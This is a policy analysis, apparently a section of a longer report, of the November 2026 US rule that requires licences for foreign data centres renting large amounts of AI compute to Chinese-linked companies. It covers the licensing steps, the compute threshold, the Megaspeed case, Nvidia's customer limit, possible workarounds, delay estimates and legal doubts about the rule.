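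Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Poland. On the account in the National Law Review (2026), the sale goes through these steps:

1. The seller finds out who will use the chips. The rule covers companies based in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. A company based elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places, so the rule treats a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance as Chinese.
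2. The seller adds up the compute that covered companies can use at the data centre. If the total exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the sale needs a licence. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
3. The seller collects evidence. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.
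4. The seller checks for an exemption. The main one is for data centres that give covered companies compute only for recommendation systems, which rank, filter or suggest content and products. The seller must report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates new content doesn't qualify.
5. If no exemption applies, the seller requests a licence, which BIS grants or refuses case by case. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and has published no criteria for deciding them.

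Even when the sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the data centre that serving covered companies above the threshold later would require a licence. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. If the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs BIS's permission.

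Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule text quoted by Morrison Foerster. That threat is serious for an operator that plans to keep buying American chips, but less so for one with a full building and no plans to expand, at least until its chips need replacing.

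The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on illegally. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report each month, so Oracle could bring chips to its site on the Indonesian island of Batam without this licence. Renting those chips to Tencent would require the rule's other licence, which has no exception for American operators.

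### A threshold of 758 H100s

An H100 scores 15,832 units of total processing performance, so the threshold of 12,000,000 is about 758 of them. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed throughout, they deliver

758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about ten and a half years. In 90 days they could perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 12 percent of the compute behind GPT-4. The rule therefore applies far below both frontier training and the 10^26 FLOP at which Biden's order would have required a report.

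The table compares the threshold with rentals and clusters from earlier sections. It uses the National Law Review's figure of 36,000 units for a B200 and assumes that all the Blackwell chips are B200s.

| Customer or use | Chips | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, from Oracle (reported cancelled) | 100,000, if H100s | 132 times |
| ByteDance, in Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwells | 108 times |
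| Tencent, from Datasection | 15,000 Blackwells | 45 times |
| Training Kimi K3, on DePue's estimate | 4,500 Blackwells | 13.5 times |
| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwells | 7 times |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University's cybersecurity school | 16 H200s | 2 percent |
| Running a trillion-parameter open-weight model | 16 H100s | 2 percent |

The Chinese companies' rentals of known size are all well above the threshold. The cluster that DePue thinks trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also well above it, although that run would probably have used less than 10^26 FLOP. Small customers, such as armed groups, hackers or a university department with two servers, are far below the threshold, so the rule does little about them.

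The rule counts available capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A customer therefore cannot stay under the limit by training more slowly, which Voci's proposed reporting test would have allowed. For the same reason, the rule also covers companies that only run finished models.

The total appears to combine all of a data centre's covered customers. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that "companies within the IFR's [interim final rule's] scope" receive at a site or at linked sites. On that reading, 50 Chinese start-ups renting 16 H100s each at one data centre would put it over the threshold, although none of them could train a large model.

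A single customer could rent 700 H100s from each of 47 unconnected data centres, which would be enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. But the chips would have to exchange data across all 47 sites, which is slow, and connecting the sites might make them count as one data centre. Splitting works much better for running a finished model, because separate copies don't need to communicate.

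### Data centres inside the United States

The rule apparently doesn't cover chips in the United States, because a chip sent from an American supplier to a data centre in Virginia hasn't been exported. National Law Review and ChinaTalk both interpret the text this way, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. There was no sign of a clarification by early December. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), dated 1 December, mentions none, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes restrictions on foreign data centres.

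A clarification might not be enough. Tan said before the rule came out that BIS has no authority over sales to companies operating in the United States, even subsidiaries of foreign parents, because those sales aren't exports. If he is right, Congress would have to act. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to identify these customers, but it never took effect. A Chinese company that isn't under sanctions can therefore probably rent 30,000 H100s in Virginia under its own name, although a data centre in Johor would need a licence to rent 800 to the same company.

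### Who is behind the customer

The parent-company test deals with the simplest disguise, a Chinese company renting through a foreign subsidiary. The rule also covers compute that an intermediary obtains for a covered company, so it should make no legal difference if ByteDance rents through a reseller. According to Jones Day, a licence is also required when someone uses the compute to train models for a covered company. That would include a contractor in Singapore who rents chips to train a model and delivers only the finished file to a client in Shanghai.

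Companies with Chinese owners but no Chinese parent are harder to classify. Jones Day describes the rule as covering companies that people in the listed countries own or control, while WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster mention only headquarters and ultimate parents. The difference matters for a start-up whose founders move its head office from Beijing to Singapore. Sellers must ask about such ownership under either reading, and BIS said it wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

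All of this depends on what the data centre tells the chip supplier, which in turn depends on what the data centre's customer tells it. That customer may itself be a reseller. The presumption of knowledge works well against a data centre that refuses to answer, but much less well against a false answer with good paperwork, which Corvane Labs would supply. Tan adds that BIS already has trouble enforcing its rules on hardware, so providers would have to do most of the customer checks.

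There is little evidence about how often Chinese companies will lie. Their openness about rentals that looked lawful at the time is weak evidence of what they will do now.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Acting on a suspicion can take a long time, as the case of Megaspeed shows. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov summarises a New York Times investigation from October 2025 that traced Megaspeed to a Singapore unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Megaspeed then spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips.

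The newspaper alleged that Megaspeed made these chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. As most companies understood the law, renting the chips out was probably legal, but shipping them to China without a licence was not. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

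MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed an executive. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list that month. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments' joint statement promised action against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not a criminal charge.

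The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Singapore and Malaysia were also looking into whether servers or chips that passed through Malaysia had gone on to destinations other than those exporters had declared. Neither inquiry had produced a public finding.

The supplier's no-sell list named the doubtful customer but may not have stopped shipments to its subsidiary. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that the Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large deliveries of Nvidia chips for eight months afterwards. Nvidia said it had the Commerce Department's permission.

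*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The listing is an official decision that the company is a risk, and it doesn't require a conviction. It came 17 months after the inspection, long enough for a customer to complete five consecutive 90-day training runs. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings.

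The new rule would have required Nvidia to ask who Megaspeed's customers were. If Megaspeed hadn't answered, Nvidia would have had a reason to stop selling to it. But customer checks can't detect a data centre that secretly ships its servers to China, because nobody is renting those servers. Inspections and the licence requirement for the five high-risk countries are better suited to that problem.

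### Nvidia's own limit on Chinese customers

Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers, which also restricts rentals. According to Yeni Safak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, five people with knowledge of the matter described the limit, which applies only to future contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that the instructions were verbal and applied worldwide.

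The 49 percent figure may be based on a 2023 rule. BIS now says that this rule already required a licence to supply a data centre if a Chinese company was its main remote user, with more than half of the compute. If a provider's Chinese customers together use less than 49 percent, no single one can use more than half. Nvidia has not explained the figure, though, so this connection is a guess.

A percentage limit is also weak for large sites. A provider with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, which is 65 times the BIS threshold and enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 60 days. The limit would reduce the total compute rented to Chinese companies more than it would prevent any particular training run. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it is "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US", so some data centres may have to leave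 capacity unused.

Nvidia can apply its limit much faster than BIS can process licences, and every provider that wants new Nvidia chips has reason to comply. But Nvidia also profits from selling to providers with Chinese customers, and because it gave the instruction quietly and verbally, it can relax it the same way.

### Where a refused customer could go

Chinese companies have already switched sources of compute. Nvidia cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half, and according to Tom's Hardware this encouraged more Chinese groups to lease chips. If leasing becomes difficult too, they have several alternatives, though most are worse.

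Chinese chips are scarce. Tom's Hardware puts this year's supply at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million. About a million of those chips come from factories outside China, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use such factories. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that the chip manufacturers TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and others. The rule therefore restricts both the rented chips and part of the supply that might replace them.

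A smuggled rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October, more than four and a half times the price of about $600,000 elsewhere. A rich company could pay this for a few racks, but equipping a frontier-scale cluster this way would be extremely expensive and would probably attract attention. The premium also suggests that buyers in China have no cheap substitute, so refusing them compute hinders them.

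Renting in a different foreign country shouldn't avoid the data centre control, because it applies worldwide. After the White House drew attention to Moonshot's use of a facility in Thailand, the company discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells in Europe to run its models. A cluster of 8,000 would be about 24 times the threshold and would need a licence in Europe too.

American data centres are the most obvious way around the rule, and both Tan and ChinaTalk raise the possibility that Chinese companies will turn to them. This would defeat the rule if the government wants to deny those companies compute, but it might be an improvement if the government mainly wants to observe them and be able to cut them off, since American providers have to obey American courts. The government would still need a way to identify the customers, which is the purpose of customer screening.

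A refused company could also rely more on other developers' work, by distilling their models or stealing their parameters. ChinaTalk expects tighter limits on compute to make good security at American laboratories more important. The company would still need chips to run the resulting model.

### How much delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk estimates how many months the rule delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute. Its model includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, where rented compute makes up about a third of China's total.

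The basic calculation is simple. A country that loses a third of its compute must increase what remains by half to get back to the earlier level. If its supply doubles every year, that takes

12 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 7 months.

If supply from other sources doubles every 18 months, the delay is about ten and a half months. A rule that removes a given share of compute causes a longer delay when those sources grow more slowly.

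ChinaTalk finds that the rule delays China by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented compute it stops. A six-month delay would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute. How much the rule stops depends on how much it covers, how often BIS grants licences, and how much compute gets through illegally.

The next table uses invented values to show how the three factors combine, at 1.1 months for every ten points. It assumes the factors are independent, so the share stopped is their product.

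| Enforcement | Rented compute covered | Share refused a licence | Share of refusals that hold | Rented compute stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68% | 7.5 months |
| Moderate | 90% | 80% | 75% | 54% | 6 months |
| Lax | 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% | 2 months |

None of the values in the lax case is extreme, but together they reduce the delay to two months. ChinaTalk attributes about half the spread in its results to uncertainty about the rule's reach. The exemption for recommendation systems could lower coverage a lot if ByteDance claims it for much of the capacity in Johor. An official would have to decide which of ByteDance's chips rank videos and which train language models, even though the same hardware can do both.

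Political will is just as uncertain. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department now decides the licence applications. If it approves most of them to protect relations with Beijing, the rule will produce good records of who rents compute but will delay the target actors very little.

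A long delay in getting compute may delay capability by less. ChinaTalk expects the gap between American and Chinese models to be narrower than the gap in compute, because a follower can learn from the leader's methods and outputs.

### The argument for leaving access open

Tan gives several reasons to let Chinese companies keep renting. One is that American agencies can collect intelligence through American cloud providers, though he considers it an open question whether this is worth the risk.

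This argument fits the actual rentals badly, because many of the known ones were with foreign providers such as Datasection and Indosat, over which US surveillance law gives the government much less power. The argument is stronger for American data centres, but according to Tan, Chinese companies tend to avoid those because US surveillance law reaches them.

Another reason is that the United States could have held the threat of cutting off cloud access in reserve for a crisis, and Tan warns that it can use this threat only once. China could also retaliate. After the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. China controls 93 percent of global magnet manufacturing, on which American defence companies partly depend.

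Supporters of restrictions reply that this leverage is already shrinking because Beijing is pushing companies towards Chinese chips. They also argue that unrestricted renting weakens another bargaining tool, licences to buy chips slightly better than China's own. A company that can rent the best chips in Malaysia has little reason to want a licence for weaker ones. The November rule leaves officials with more leverage than a ban would, because they can grant, refuse or delay each licence.

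The commercial argument against screening is that it drives customers to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia told the news agency AFP that if the world's clouds rely on foreign chips, the models and applications that run on them will be foreign too. Tan thinks data centres in Southeast Asia might choose Chinese chips to avoid the cost of checking customers. For now they would struggle to get any, because Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand at home. The argument is therefore weak in 2026, but it could become much stronger in a few years if Chinese production grows faster than domestic demand.

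Supporters add that renting chips to Chinese developers also does commercial harm, because it helps them compete with American developers. That harm falls mostly on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia and the cloud providers earn money from the rentals, so American companies don't all have the same interest in the question.

### Doubts about the legal authority

BIS may lack the power to do everything in the rule. It earlier advised that renting out compute fell outside its regulations, and it supported a new statute, which suggests that it once had the same doubt.

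The part of the rule about new sales looks fairly safe legally. Tan, who wrote before the rule, thought BIS could restrict foreign clouds by attaching conditions to exports of American chips. It is more doubtful that BIS can require a data centre to get permission to rent out chips it has had for years. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which legal prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

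BIS's 2023 rule restricted exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, without mentioning rental. BIS now treats the rule as having covered data centres whose main user was Chinese. WilmerHale reports that BIS encourages companies that broke the rule to disclose this voluntarily. A company that did so would be admitting to an offence that it could reasonably have thought didn't exist. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

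The Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Representative Michael Lawler, would settle most of these questions. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would allow, but not require, BIS to regulate remote access to controlled technology as it regulates exports, including by requiring licences and imposing penalties. Tan says it would also cover data centres inside the United States.

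A version from 2024 also passed the House and then stalled in the Senate. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the current Senate bill, but WilmerHale confirmed on 18 November that the act was still not law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Lawmakers may get a similar result through the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were considering adding parts of several chip bills to it, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. The latest version of that act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or remote access to them. By 1 December the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader had said they supported adding chip restrictions, but they had not agreed on the text.
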